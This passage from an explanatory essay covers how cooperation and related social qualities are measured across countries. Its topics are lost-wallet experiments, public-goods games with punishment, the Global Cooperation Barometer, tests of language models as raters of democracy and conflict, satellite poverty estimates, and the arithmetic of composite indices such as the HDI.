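E = (104 − 80) ÷ (128 − 80) = 0.5

The group achieved half of the possible gain. The score does not show that the most generous player finished last, with less than they would have had if nobody had contributed.

For a real society, nobody knows U or B. No society has existed without coordination, and the estimate of U depends on whether the imagined society lacks only police or also contracts, promises and families. B depends on policies nobody has tried, and on how different people's welfare is added up. If a country's welfare is 70, its score is 0.5 when U is 40 and B is 100, but 0.25 when U is 60 and B is 100, and 0.75 when U is 40 and B is 80.

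Economists can sometimes estimate both numbers for a narrower problem. The World Bank calculated in 2017 that the world's sea fisheries earned a net benefit of about $3 billion in 2012 and could earn about $86 billion a year if fleets fished less and let stocks recover. In theory, boats keep joining an unregulated fishery until the profit is gone, so U is roughly zero and the score is about 0.03. Researchers who simulate societies of AI agents can also calculate both numbers, because they write the payoffs themselves. To compare whole countries, researchers have mostly had to observe what people do when helping others means giving something up.

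### Lost wallets in 40 countries

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities. A research assistant took each wallet to the front desk of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, said they had found it on the street around the corner, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many recipients emailed the owner within 100 days.

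On average, recipients reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose to 72 per cent. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the increase, since security cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

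Returning a banknote makes the owner richer and the recipient poorer by the same amount, so it adds nothing to their joint welfare. Returning a key does add to it, because the key is worth something to the owner and nothing to the recipient. In the same three countries, Cohn and colleagues found that recipients were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key. This comparison is the part of the experiment closest to cooperation as defined above. The rest mostly measures honesty, which matters for cooperation because people join shared projects more readily if they don't expect strangers to cheat them.

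Some evidence suggests that wallet reports reflect behaviour elsewhere. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2020) compared cities using an index of dishonest behaviour, such as cheating on taxes and official corruption. Cities with more dishonest behaviour tended to have lower reporting rates, with a correlation of −0.69 across 16 Italian cities and −0.37 across 24 American ones. Across countries, wallet reports predicted GDP and government effectiveness better than almost any survey question it tested. Wealth and good government may also make people more honest, so this does not show that honesty makes countries rich.

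Asking people how honest others are is less reliable. The Wellbeing Research Centre (2025) reports that people get wallets back about twice as often as they expect. Yet when Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the return rate for wallets without money in the United States, they guessed 73 per cent on average, but the true figure was 39. Expectations may still help to rank countries, because the World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* found that more wallets came back in countries where people expected them to.

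### The dispute over China

Reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked how many wallets they could recover. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Recipients sent emails at about the same rate as before, but the recovery rate was significantly higher than the rate in the original study. Many recipients had evidently kept the wallet safe without sending an email. Yang and colleagues suggested that people in collectivist cultures are more likely to show honesty in this way, and reported that recovery was more likely in the more collectivist Chinese provinces.

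Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied that the link with collectivism came from an error in the regression and disappeared once they corrected it. If they are right, Yang and colleagues have lost their explanation, but their finding that receptionists kept wallets safe still stands. A receptionist who puts a wallet away for its owner hasn't stolen it, so the email rate probably understates honesty in China. It may understate honesty in the other 39 countries too, but nobody has collected comparable recovery rates there, so China's true place in the ranking is unknown.

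However, the email is the better test of cooperation. The assistant claimed to have found the wallet outside, so the owner would have had no particular reason to ask at that desk. Keeping the wallet in a drawer would therefore not have helped the owner.

### Wallets in the comparison countries

Smithsonian Magazine gives exact rates for the United States and China. For Norway and Malaysia, Gizmodo reports only whether most recipients wrote to the owner.

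| Country | Reported without money | Reported with money | GDP per person (US$) | Peace rank, of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Over half | Over half | 87,000 | 33 |
| United States | 39% | 57% | 86,000 | 134 |
| Malaysia | Under half | Under half | 12,000 | 12 |
| China | 7% | 22% | 13,000 | 118 |

According to the Taipei Times (2019), Norway was in the top two of the 40 countries and China was in the bottom three with Peru and Morocco, so Malaysia ranks above China. For wallets with money, the four countries rank in the same order as for GDP per person, except that Malaysia and China, whose incomes are nearly equal, swap places. But Cohn and colleagues found that most of the variation between countries remained after they allowed for GDP.

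The peace index ranks the four countries quite differently. The United States comes last for peace but second for returning wallets, while Malaysia falls from first for peace to third for wallets. The two results are compatible, because a country can have many guns and prisoners and also have receptionists who write to the owners of lost wallets.

People in China report much more trust in surveys than Americans do, but Americans were far more likely to contact the stranger who had lost the wallet. This fits with people in China interpreting "most people" more narrowly, although the dispute over emails weakens the evidence.

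### Groups that punish contributors

Cooperation among people who meet repeatedly also depends on how they treat those who contribute nothing. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had 1,120 people in 16 cities, mostly students, play the four-player game described above. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. In one version, players could spend tokens after every round to punish each other, and each token took three from the person punished.

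In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished those who contributed little, and contributions averaged about 18 of the 20 tokens. In some other cities, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some were probably taking revenge for earlier punishment. Contributions in Athens averaged only about 6 tokens. This "antisocial" punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

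Punishment can sharply lower the efficiency score. In the earlier example, suppose the player who contributed everything spends 4 tokens punishing the one who contributed nothing. The group loses 16 tokens, and its score for the round falls from 0.5 to 0.17. That may be worthwhile if the punished player contributes more in later rounds. But if the punished player spends 4 tokens retaliating, the generous player is left with nothing and the group loses another 16 tokens. The score falls to −0.17, which means the group would have kept more tokens with no pot at all.

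The experiment included two of the comparison countries. Students in Chengdu, China, contributed about 14 tokens in the version with punishment, close to Bonn and Melbourne but below Boston's 18. One group of students can't represent a country of 1.4 billion people. Still, China would rank near the bottom of the world if the score used only the wallet results, and near the middle of the cities studied if it used only this game.

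### The Global Cooperation Barometer

*The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), produced by the World Economic Forum with the consultancy McKinsey, measures cooperation between countries. It combines 41 metrics in five areas, or "pillars". *Action metrics* are meant to record cooperation itself, and *outcome metrics* its results.

| Pillar | Action metrics | Outcome metrics | Change in 2024 |
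|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and capital | 7, such as goods trade and foreign aid | 3, such as developing countries' share of manufacturing exports | Flat |
| Innovation and technology | 6, such as international students | 3, such as the price of batteries | Up about 3% |
| Climate and natural capital | 5, such as climate finance | 3, such as greenhouse gas emissions | Up |
| Health and wellness | 4, such as aid for health | 4, such as life expectancy | Flat |
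| Peace and security | 3, such as peacekeeping operations per conflict | 3, such as deaths in conflicts | Down |

The Forum scales every metric so that its 2020 value is 1, and inverts some so that a rise is always an improvement. Within each pillar, it averages the action metrics and the outcome metrics separately, then takes the mean of the two results. The overall score is the average of the five pillars. That score was largely unchanged in 2024, but peace and security fell sharply, and the number of forcibly displaced people reached a record 123 million.

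Equal weights at each step do not give the metrics equal weight in the total. The price of a lithium-ion battery counts for 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 3.3 per cent. Goods trade shares its half of a pillar with six other metrics, so it counts for only 1.4 per cent. The 16 outcome metrics together account for half of the total.

The base year also matters, because many international activities collapsed in 2020. Suppose one metric goes from 100 in 2019 to 50 in 2020 and 110 in 2024, while another stays at 100 in 2020 and falls to 85 in 2024. If each is divided by its 2019 value, their average falls from 1 in 2019 to 0.975 in 2024. If each is divided by its 2020 value, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.525. The Forum chose 2020 to separate the trends before the pandemic from those after it. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives extra weight to whatever the pandemic had temporarily reduced. With any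 base year, the result shows only how cooperation has changed, not whether countries achieve most of the possible gains from it or hardly any.

Some of the 2024 figures are estimates, including those for climate finance, which the Forum calculated by extending the average growth rate of 2013–23. The Forum lists climate finance among the largest increases in its pillar, but part of that rise is assumed. The finance figures also include domestic funding, so a country's spending on its own solar farms counts as international cooperation.

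When two firms trade for profit, each is acting in its own interest, so the sale is no more cooperative than buying a loaf of bread. The cooperation is in the rules that make trade easier, such as an agreement between governments to keep tariffs low when each is tempted to protect its own producers. Tariffs would measure this cooperation more directly than the volume of trade, which also changes with fuel prices and consumer tastes.

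Life expectancy is a weaker measure still. It rises when a country builds sewers or its people stop smoking, and the Forum concedes that factors other than cooperation influence its outcome metrics. It attributes the steadiness of the health pillar partly to recovery after the pandemic. Aid for health, a much more direct measure of cooperation, fell by 6 per cent in 2024. There is a case for including outcomes, since meetings and treaties are useless if nobody benefits, but they should be outcomes that cooperation largely controls, such as how many children receive vaccines that other countries paid for.

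The peace and security pillar fell partly because of how it is calculated. Two of its metrics divide UN activity by the number of conflicts, and a third is the number of conflicts. If conflicts increased by a quarter and the UN did as much as before, both ratios would fall by 20 per cent and the third metric would worsen too. But some of the decline is real. The Security Council passed 46 resolutions in 2024, down from 50 in 2023, and the number of people serving in multilateral peace operations fell by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2024.

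When the Forum surveyed 171 members of its expert network, 85 per cent said that the world was less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024. The barometer's data end in 2024, so this finding does not contradict its stable total.

### Cartels, corrupt networks and armies

A more basic objection is that cooperation can be harmful. The members of a cartel keep their prices high although each could gain by undercutting the others. Corrupt officials and the firms that bribe them keep promises that no court would enforce. A perfectly disciplined cartel gets an efficiency score of 1 if the calculation includes only its members.

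To deal with much of this, the score should include the welfare of everyone affected, whether or not they agreed to take part. Suppose a town's uncoordinated welfare is 100 and its best attainable welfare is 120. If a cartel of builders gains 10 and its customers lose 15, the town's welfare falls to 95 and its score is −0.25.

The score then depends heavily on who counts as affected, as the example of an army shows. Soldiers take enormous risks for each other, and an invading army may serve its own country's interests very well, but the score will be quite different once the people it invades are included. Even an army that defends its country harms enemy soldiers, and some people would refuse to give those soldiers' losses equal weight. Someone has to decide whose welfare goes into W before calculating it, so we can't use the score to settle that question.

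The same difficulty affects the barometer's main explanation for its stable total. The Forum argues that cooperation is moving from global institutions to smaller groups of friendly countries. Some of these groups, such as the one through which Laos, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore trade electricity, probably do outsiders little harm. Others may benefit their members partly by harming outsiders. American imports from China fell by about 20 per cent in the first seven months of 2025, while imports from closer partners in Europe and Asia rose. If buyers have just switched from a cheaper supplier to a friendlier one, total trade may hold steady even though the buyers and the old supplier are both worse off.

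## How language models rate countries, and how accurately

The wallet experiment needed research assistants in 355 cities and covered only 40 countries, whereas a language model can rate almost every country within hours. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, answer 53 questions about democracy for each of 171 countries. The 9,063 answers cost about 11 US cents at OpenAI's lowest rates. Finding out how many of them are right is much harder.

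### From a written scale to a score

A rating usually starts with a written scale. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks human experts to score countries on such scales. Its scale for academic freedom runs from 0, where censorship and intimidation are frequent, to 4, where there are no restrictions. To get a rating from a language model, a researcher sends it the question, the levels of the scale, a country and a year, and asks for a number.

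The wording of the scale matters a great deal. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave several models descriptions of 37,709 terrorist incidents and asked them to classify each by type of attack. When Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model, was given only the names of the categories, it identified 28 per cent of the assassinations. With the database's written definitions, it identified 75 per cent. Its score for bombings fell from 85 to 73 per cent, probably because the definitions count a bombing that targets a prominent person as an assassination, which makes the two categories harder to tell apart.

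The model also needs evidence. It can recall what it learned in training, search the web or read documents that the researcher supplies. Models are good at scoring documents they are given. Denney and DiGiuseppe had three models place 18 British party manifestos on an economic left-right scale, one sentence at a time, and the results correlated with those of political scientists at 0.97 or 0.98. When the same models scored democracy from memory, their average correlations with the experts were between 0.59 and 0.68. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

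Some researchers ask the model for reasons before asking for a score. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) used a model to score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10. For Britain in 1829–38, the model first listed events such as the creation of London's police force, which strengthened the state, and the Reform Act of 1832, which strengthened society. Songhori's program then sent the model that list and the scores for all earlier decades in a second request, which asked for the two new scores. Including the earlier scores keeps the series from changing erratically, but an early mistake can affect every later decade.

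A researcher can also repeat the question, but a model can give consistent answers that are often wrong. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent GPT-6 Luna identical requests in several of their tests, it gave the same answer 95 to 97 per cent of the time, yet it matched V-Dem's experts exactly on only 52 per cent of the democracy questions. Asking several models is more informative, although they may have learned from the same texts.

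### Internal conflict in the Global Peace Index

In the Global Peace Index 2026, a language model grades the intensity of internal conflict, which makes up 6.3 per cent of the total score. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the model searches the web, then works down a nine-level scale from the top and selects the highest level that the evidence clearly meets. It then explains why the country doesn't belong one level higher or lower.

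| Level | Description | Score in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline structural grievances | 1 |
| 2 | Non-violent mobilisation | 1.5 |
| 3 | Heightened rhetoric and polarisation | 2 |
| 4 | Institutional strain and political impasse | 2.5 |
| 5 | Isolated incidents of low-level violence | 3 |
| 6 | Localised organised violence | 3.5 |
| 7 | Geographic diffusion of organised violence | 4 |
| 8 | State of emergency | 4.5 |
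| 9 | Armed conflict | 5 |

The Institute's appendix gives armed conflict a score of 4, presumably a misprint for 5, since the other levels rise in steps of 0.5.

Each level adds about 0.03 to a country's total score, while raising military spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP would add 0.02. If the model graded a country two levels too high, the country's score would be about 0.06 too high, which is about half the change that accompanied China's fall of 11 places in 2026.

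Some of the levels fit the construct poorly. The lowest four describe politics without violence, so a country with a deadlocked parliament and no political violence could score 2.5. A state of emergency is a legal measure, yet it ranks above organised violence that has spread across a country. A model that applied the labels literally would put El Salvador on the second-highest level because of its state of exception, despite its low official homicide rate. The Institute may give the model fuller instructions, which would make this result less likely.

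Human analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit used to do this grading on a five-level scale from no conflict to severe crisis, according to Vision of Humanity's *Exploring the 23 Indicators of Peace*, a page on the Institute's website. The Unit's role has shrunk in other ways too. It graded five indicators according to Vision of Humanity's *Understanding the Global Peace Index Methodology*, but three according to the 2026 report, although that report's list of sources credits the Unit's analysts with only two.

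Replacing analysts with a model complicates comparisons over time. If the model is stricter than the analysts were, a country can appear to deteriorate when nothing there has changed. The Institute could avoid this by having the model regrade earlier years, and its reference to grading each "country-year" suggests it may have done so. But a model that grades 2019 today has also been trained on text about 2020, which could influence the grade.

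A country analyst proposes each of the Unit's grades, a regional director compares it with others in the region, a central team checks that it is comparable worldwide, and an outside panel can question it. The Institute's methodological appendices describe no equivalent review of the model's grades. They also omit the model's name, the number of runs and any comparison with the analysts' earlier grades, so they provide no validation of the indicator.

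A basic check would be easy, because the index already contains counts of deaths from internal conflict. Twenty countries had more than 1,000 such deaths in 2025, and the model should have put all of them on the top level. The middle of the scale would be harder to check, because there the model has to distinguish heightened rhetoric from institutional strain, and there is nothing obvious to count.

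The Sentience Readiness Index (2026), which rates how well prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, combines model scoring with expert review. Review should catch large errors, but reviewers who see a model's score before forming their own view may stay close to it. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the score is right. A more convincing check would have experts score a random sample of countries without seeing the model's scores.

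### Reproducing V-Dem's democracy scores

V-Dem allows a better test, because human experts have answered the same questions about the same countries. Typically, about six experts rate a country on each question. V-Dem combines their answers with a statistical model that accounts for some experts rating more harshly than others.

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) put V-Dem's questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1, covering 54 indicators in 171 countries for 2023. The questions called for judgement on matters such as media bias against opposition parties, and the models answered from memory. They rarely refused, and GPT-4o declined only 5 of the 9,234 questions.

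For each country, Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's scores and the experts'. It averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1. A high correlation means that the model's scores reflect a country's relative strengths and weaknesses, such as whether its elections are cleaner than its courts, but the scores can still be too high or too low overall. If experts give a country 4, 3, 3 and 1 on four questions and a model gives 3, 2, 2 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every score is one point too low.

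On average, GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points below the experts, and Llama-3.1 scored them 0.5 points above. GPT-4o scored about 80 per cent of countries too low, and Llama-3.1 scored 97 per cent too high. Both models' scores were close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agreed, mostly rich democracies such as Denmark. The differences were larger for countries on which the experts disagreed, such as Rwanda and Libya. This pattern suggests that a model's democracy scores are more reliable for Norway than for China.

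Weidmann and colleagues found that averaging the two models' scores cut the mean difference from the experts to about 0.1. This worked because one model rated countries more harshly than the experts and the other more generously, which a researcher could not have known in advance. Averaging barely improved the match with the experts' pattern of scores within each country. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's reanalysis, the average had a correlation of 0.64 with the experts, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o alone.

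### Scores that had changed

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test in September 2026 on 53 of the indicators, using the newer models GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV. JEV is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The table compares all five models with V-Dem's scores for 2023. A negative difference means the model's scores were harsher than the experts'. The last column covers only the 877 of 9,041 scores that had changed since 2022.

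| Model | Average correlation | Average difference | Exact matches, all scores | Exact matches, changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

Most wrong answers were one level off. For every model except Llama-3.1, about 90 per cent of answers were within one level of the experts' score. The three newer models all scored countries slightly lower than the experts did, so averaging their scores would leave a bias of about −0.14.

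Every model did 13 to 18 percentage points worse on the scores that had changed. This is a serious weakness in a rater, since people consult an annual index largely to learn what has changed. Copying V-Dem's 2022 scores would have matched 90 per cent of its 2023 scores, far more than any of the models did.

If a researcher treated every difference between V-Dem's scores for 2022 and JEV's answers as a sign of change, at least four in five of those differences would be false alarms. JEV got about 3,600 of the unchanged scores wrong, and only 877 scores had really changed.

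The models may have relied on a country's reputation, which changes more slowly than actual conditions. But scores that have changed may also be harder for any rater to reproduce. V-Dem's statistical model first produces a finer estimate and then converts it to a level. A small shift in the estimate can change a country's level, and a rater can easily miss such a small shift.

GPT-6 Luna was also badly overconfident. On average it assigned a probability of 91 per cent to its chosen answer, but only 52 per cent of its answers matched the experts'. JEV's probabilities were much closer to how often its answers matched the experts'. If an index publisher used GPT-6 Luna's probabilities to calculate margins of error, the margins would be far too narrow.

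### Press freedom and life satisfaction

A model can also judge some countries more harshly than others. Researchers asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. All six rated most countries as less free than they are in the index, with the share ranging from 71 to 93 per cent. They were harshest on the countries with the freest press. Norway, long at or near the top of the index, would therefore tend to lose more points than a country in the middle.

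Weidmann and colleagues found the reverse for democracy, where the models came closest to the experts on rich democracies. A publisher therefore can't use a model's measured bias on one subject to correct its scores on another.

Five of the six models also rated press freedom in their home country more favourably than expected, given how harshly they rated countries in general. A comparison of the United States with China could therefore depend partly on whether an American or a Chinese company made the model.

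These tests compare a model's judgement with that of experts. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used a more direct benchmark, people's ratings of their own lives. They had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from information about each person. The models captured the broad relationships between life satisfaction and factors such as income and health, but were less accurate in countries that are poorly represented in the training data. Those countries often also have few surveys, so models used to fill gaps in survey data would tend to be least reliable where publishers most needed them.

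### Changes in state power over two centuries

Songhori's study tests models over a much longer period. It takes its two scales from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where the state and civil society are both strong and keep each other in check. The book tells the histories of many countries but doesn't plot any of them. Songhori had four models score twelve countries, some from 1789 onwards, for about $15 in total.

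Songhori then compared the scores from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with V-Dem's. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two series rank in exactly the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. "Change" is the change from one decade to the next.

| Country | Society, level | Society, change | State, level | State, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
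| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Lebanon | −0.20 | 0.24 | −0.39 | −0.33 |

Agreement on levels was good for some countries and absent for others. Agreement on changes is a better test, because two series that both rise over two centuries will have correlated levels even if they disagree about most individual decades. For society, agreement on changes was weaker than agreement on levels in six of the twelve countries, including China, France and the United Kingdom, and stronger in the other six. For the power of the state, agreement on changes was close to zero in France and the United Kingdom.

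However, the low correlations are partly due to the measure used for comparison. Songhori used a V-Dem measure of how much of its territory a government controls, which hardly changes in a country such as France. The models scored state power more broadly, including the capacity to tax and administer. V-Dem rates even Iran in the 1880s near the top for control of territory, while the models treated it as a weak state. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models misjudged state power. The correlation for American society is low for a similar reason, since V-Dem's score for it stays high and barely changes throughout.

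The four models agreed moderately well with each other. Their agreement about changes was roughly 0.7 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.47 for American society and 0.16 for the Indian state. All four still put the United States in the corridor, and differed mainly over how strong its central government had become.

Songhori also translated the requests into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic for five of the countries. Translation typically changed the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. But the models often reasoned in English, so they may have drawn on the same mainly English-language knowledge whatever the language of the request.

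### Recall or measurement

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that a model may have learned the expert scores in training. In Songhori's published example, the model's list of events in Britain in 1829–38 included a remark that Acemoglu and Robinson use this era as an example of a country within the corridor. That remark then went into the request for scores, so if the model places Britain in the corridor, it may only be repeating their book. Songhori accepts that V-Dem's data were almost certainly in the training material too, and treats agreement with them as a sign of consistency, not accuracy.

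A recalled score can still be correct, but it adds nothing to the work of the expert who produced it. Recall also doesn't help in rating a country that had a coup last month, because no expert has scored the country since.

Web search only partly solves this problem. A model that searches for news of a country's internal conflict may instead find last year's peace index, or pages that somebody wrote to influence the model.

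Researchers can try to separate recall from measurement by using data published after a model's training. Weidmann and colleagues did this and argued that it ruled out contamination. The models could not have copied the 2023 scores, but about 90 per cent of those scores were the same as for 2022. V-Dem had published its 2022 data a year earlier, so the models could have recalled most of the right answers.

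The changed scores give better evidence of whether the models had memorised V-Dem's data. V-Dem published its 2023 data too late for GPT-4o's training but in time for that of the three newer models. If the newer models had memorised the data, they should have matched many more of the changed scores than GPT-4o did, but they matched 35 to 38 per cent and GPT-4o matched 36 per cent. The newer models had apparently not memorised the 2023 scores in any detail, although they could still have been repeating older data and commentary about each country. One could test that by checking how often a model's wrong answers match V-Dem's previous scores.

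Denney and DiGiuseppe took another approach, asking models which of two European political parties was further to the right and building a ranking from the answers. If JEV had memorised a well-known expert survey of party positions, it should do better on the parties in that survey than on others. JEV's ranking had a correlation with the parties' manifestos of 0.62 for parties in the survey and 0.47 for the rest. This gap is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it, because most of the other parties were in countries that the survey left out that year, and JEV may have known less about those countries.

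The cleanest test would use new events. A publisher could have a model grade this year's events now, store the grades and compare them with expert scores published next spring, which the model could not have learned beforehand. The comparison should focus on countries where something changed, because a model that repeated last year's scores would otherwise look very accurate.

Researchers can also disguise the country. They write a factual description without names, ask the model for a score, then add the names and ask again. If the description scores 2 when anonymous and 3 when labelled as Norway, the extra point comes from something the model associates with Norway. The anonymous version has to leave out identifying details too, since a model could easily recognise an oil-rich Nordic monarchy with under six million people. Invented countries avoid this difficulty, and V-Dem already gives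 its human experts descriptions of invented cases to find out which of them score harshly.

### The faults of human coders

V-Dem's experts often disagree, so it would be unfair to expect models to match them more closely than the experts match one another. According to Weidmann and colleagues, the typical spread of the experts' scores (the standard deviation) is about 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, on scales that mostly have four or five levels. Some of the mismatches between models and experts must therefore reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

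Denney and DiGiuseppe estimated the effect of such disagreement in a different task, in which people judged pairs of survey answers. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 75 per cent of the time. A perfect rater could have agreed with at most 87 per cent of the individual judgements, and JEV agreed with 80 per cent. Nobody has published a similar maximum for the democracy scores, but it must be well below 100 per cent for countries such as Libya.

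Human coders may also change their standards over time. In 2024 political scientists debated whether the worldwide decline of democracy in expert ratings was partly due to experts becoming more pessimistic. Those who suspected this pointed out that more factual indicators did not show the same decline. Others defended V-Dem's data. Experts can also rely on a country's reputation, and they read each other's indices, so recall can be a problem for them as well as for language models.

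Averaging several experts' scores helps if their errors are independent. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the typical error of an average of six is 1.25 ÷ √6, or about 0.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is still about 0.95 points. Language models learn from much the same texts, so their errors are probably correlated, and an average of six models may be little more accurate than one model. Human experts who read the same newspaper and work in the same profession probably have correlated errors too, but unlike the models, some of them live in the country they score.

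Songhori suggests using models for a cheap first pass, so that experts can spend their time on cases where the models disagree. That is sensible if the experts also check some cases where the models agree, because otherwise nobody would find errors the models share.

### Poverty from satellite images

An AI system that estimates poverty from satellite images is a measuring instrument, and researchers can check its estimates by visiting households. They train it on places where surveys have recorded what people own, and it learns which image features, such as roofs, roads and lights at night, correlate with wealth. It can then estimate wealth in places without surveys.

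Yeh and colleagues (2020) tested this method on about 20,000 villages in 23 African countries. Their system explained about 70 per cent of the variation in village wealth in countries left out of its training. As with the democracy scores, change was harder to estimate. The system explained at most about half of the variation in how wealth had changed, and only for whole districts rather than villages.

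Systems that estimate wealth from images make systematic errors. When an image contains too little information, they tend to predict something close to the average, so the poorest places look less poor than they are. For example, if average wealth is 50 and predictions are only 70 per cent as far from the average as true wealth is, a village at 20 gets an estimate of 29 and a village at 80 gets 71. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) also found, in data from ten countries, that errors differed systematically between urban and rural areas. A government that used these estimates to distribute aid could miss some of the poorest villages even if the national estimate was accurate.

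## Combining several measures into one score

An estimate of village wealth, a grade for internal conflict and a survey answer about trust come in different units. To combine them into a composite index, a publisher rescales, weights and averages them, and each step can change which country ranks higher.

### Rescaling

The Human Development Index (HDI) has to combine years of life, years of schooling and dollars. The UN Development Programme, which publishes it, puts each on a scale from 0 to 1:

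rescaled value = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For life expectancy, the limits are now 20 and 85 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 scores (72 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.8. For income, the Programme applies the formula to the logarithm of income per head, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the score as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000.

The limits act as hidden weights. An extra year of life expectancy currently adds 1/65, or about 0.015, to the health score. If the scale ran from 50 to 85 instead, the same year would add 1/35, or about 0.029. Life expectancy would keep its official weight of one third, but a change in it would move the index almost twice as much.

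### Arithmetic and geometric means

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income, while another scores 0.7 for all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.7, but their geometric means are 0.62 and 0.70, so the balanced country ranks higher if the geometric mean is used.

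*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that an arithmetic mean lets a surplus in one dimension fully offset a deficit in another. With a geometric mean, equal percentage changes in any dimension have equal effects on the score. The unbalanced country could raise its HDI by the same amount by lifting its income index from 0.3 to 0.33 or its health index from 0.9 to 0.99.

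Both means belong to one family:

M = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + …)^(1/r)

Here the x's are the rescaled scores and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The arithmetic mean has r = 1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0. As r falls further, the lowest score counts for more and more, until it alone determines the result. The quadratic mean used in the UN's vulnerability index has r = 2.

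### The price of a year of life

Any such formula implies a rate of exchange between its parts. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion worked out how much extra income would leave a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes under the 2010 formula, the answer is

y × ln(y ÷ 163) ÷ (L − 20)

where y is income per head in dollars, L is life expectancy and $163 was the bottom of the income scale. Ravallion found that a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and nearly $9,000 in Qatar.

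Under the old formula for the Human Development Index (HDI), a year of life was worth about 10 per cent of income per head in every country. Under the new one, it was worth about 11 per cent in Qatar and 0.3 per cent in Zimbabwe. Since Qatar was also about 450 times as rich, a year of life there was worth more than 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe. Ravallion warned that a poor country could let its health system collapse and still improve its HDI with a little economic growth. He recommended a different formula, which would still have limited how far a high score on one dimension could make up for a low score on another.

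Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 index, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a measure of welfare, so its rates of exchange don't put a price on life. In their view, the dollar figure is high in rich countries because an extra dollar there adds so little to what people can do. This answers the charge that the UN puts a low value on Zimbabwean lives. But a government trying to raise its HDI would still face the same rates of exchange.

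The most extreme figure was due in large part to how income was rescaled. The floor of $163 was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, the lowest on record, so the country's income score was almost zero. When scores are multiplied, one close to zero leaves the others with little effect. The UN has since lowered the floor to $100. With the same Zimbabwean data, that change alone raises the value of a year of life to about $3.70.

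### Norway and Malaysia in the peace index

Like the two schools in the earlier example, countries can swap places when the weights change. The Institute for Economics & Peace gives Norway 1.243 for safety and 2.689 for militarisation in 2026, and Malaysia 1.917 and 1.204, with lower scores being more peaceful. If safety has weight w and militarisation has the rest, the totals are

Norway: 1.243w + 2.689(1 − w)

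Malaysia: 1.917w + 1.204(1 − w)

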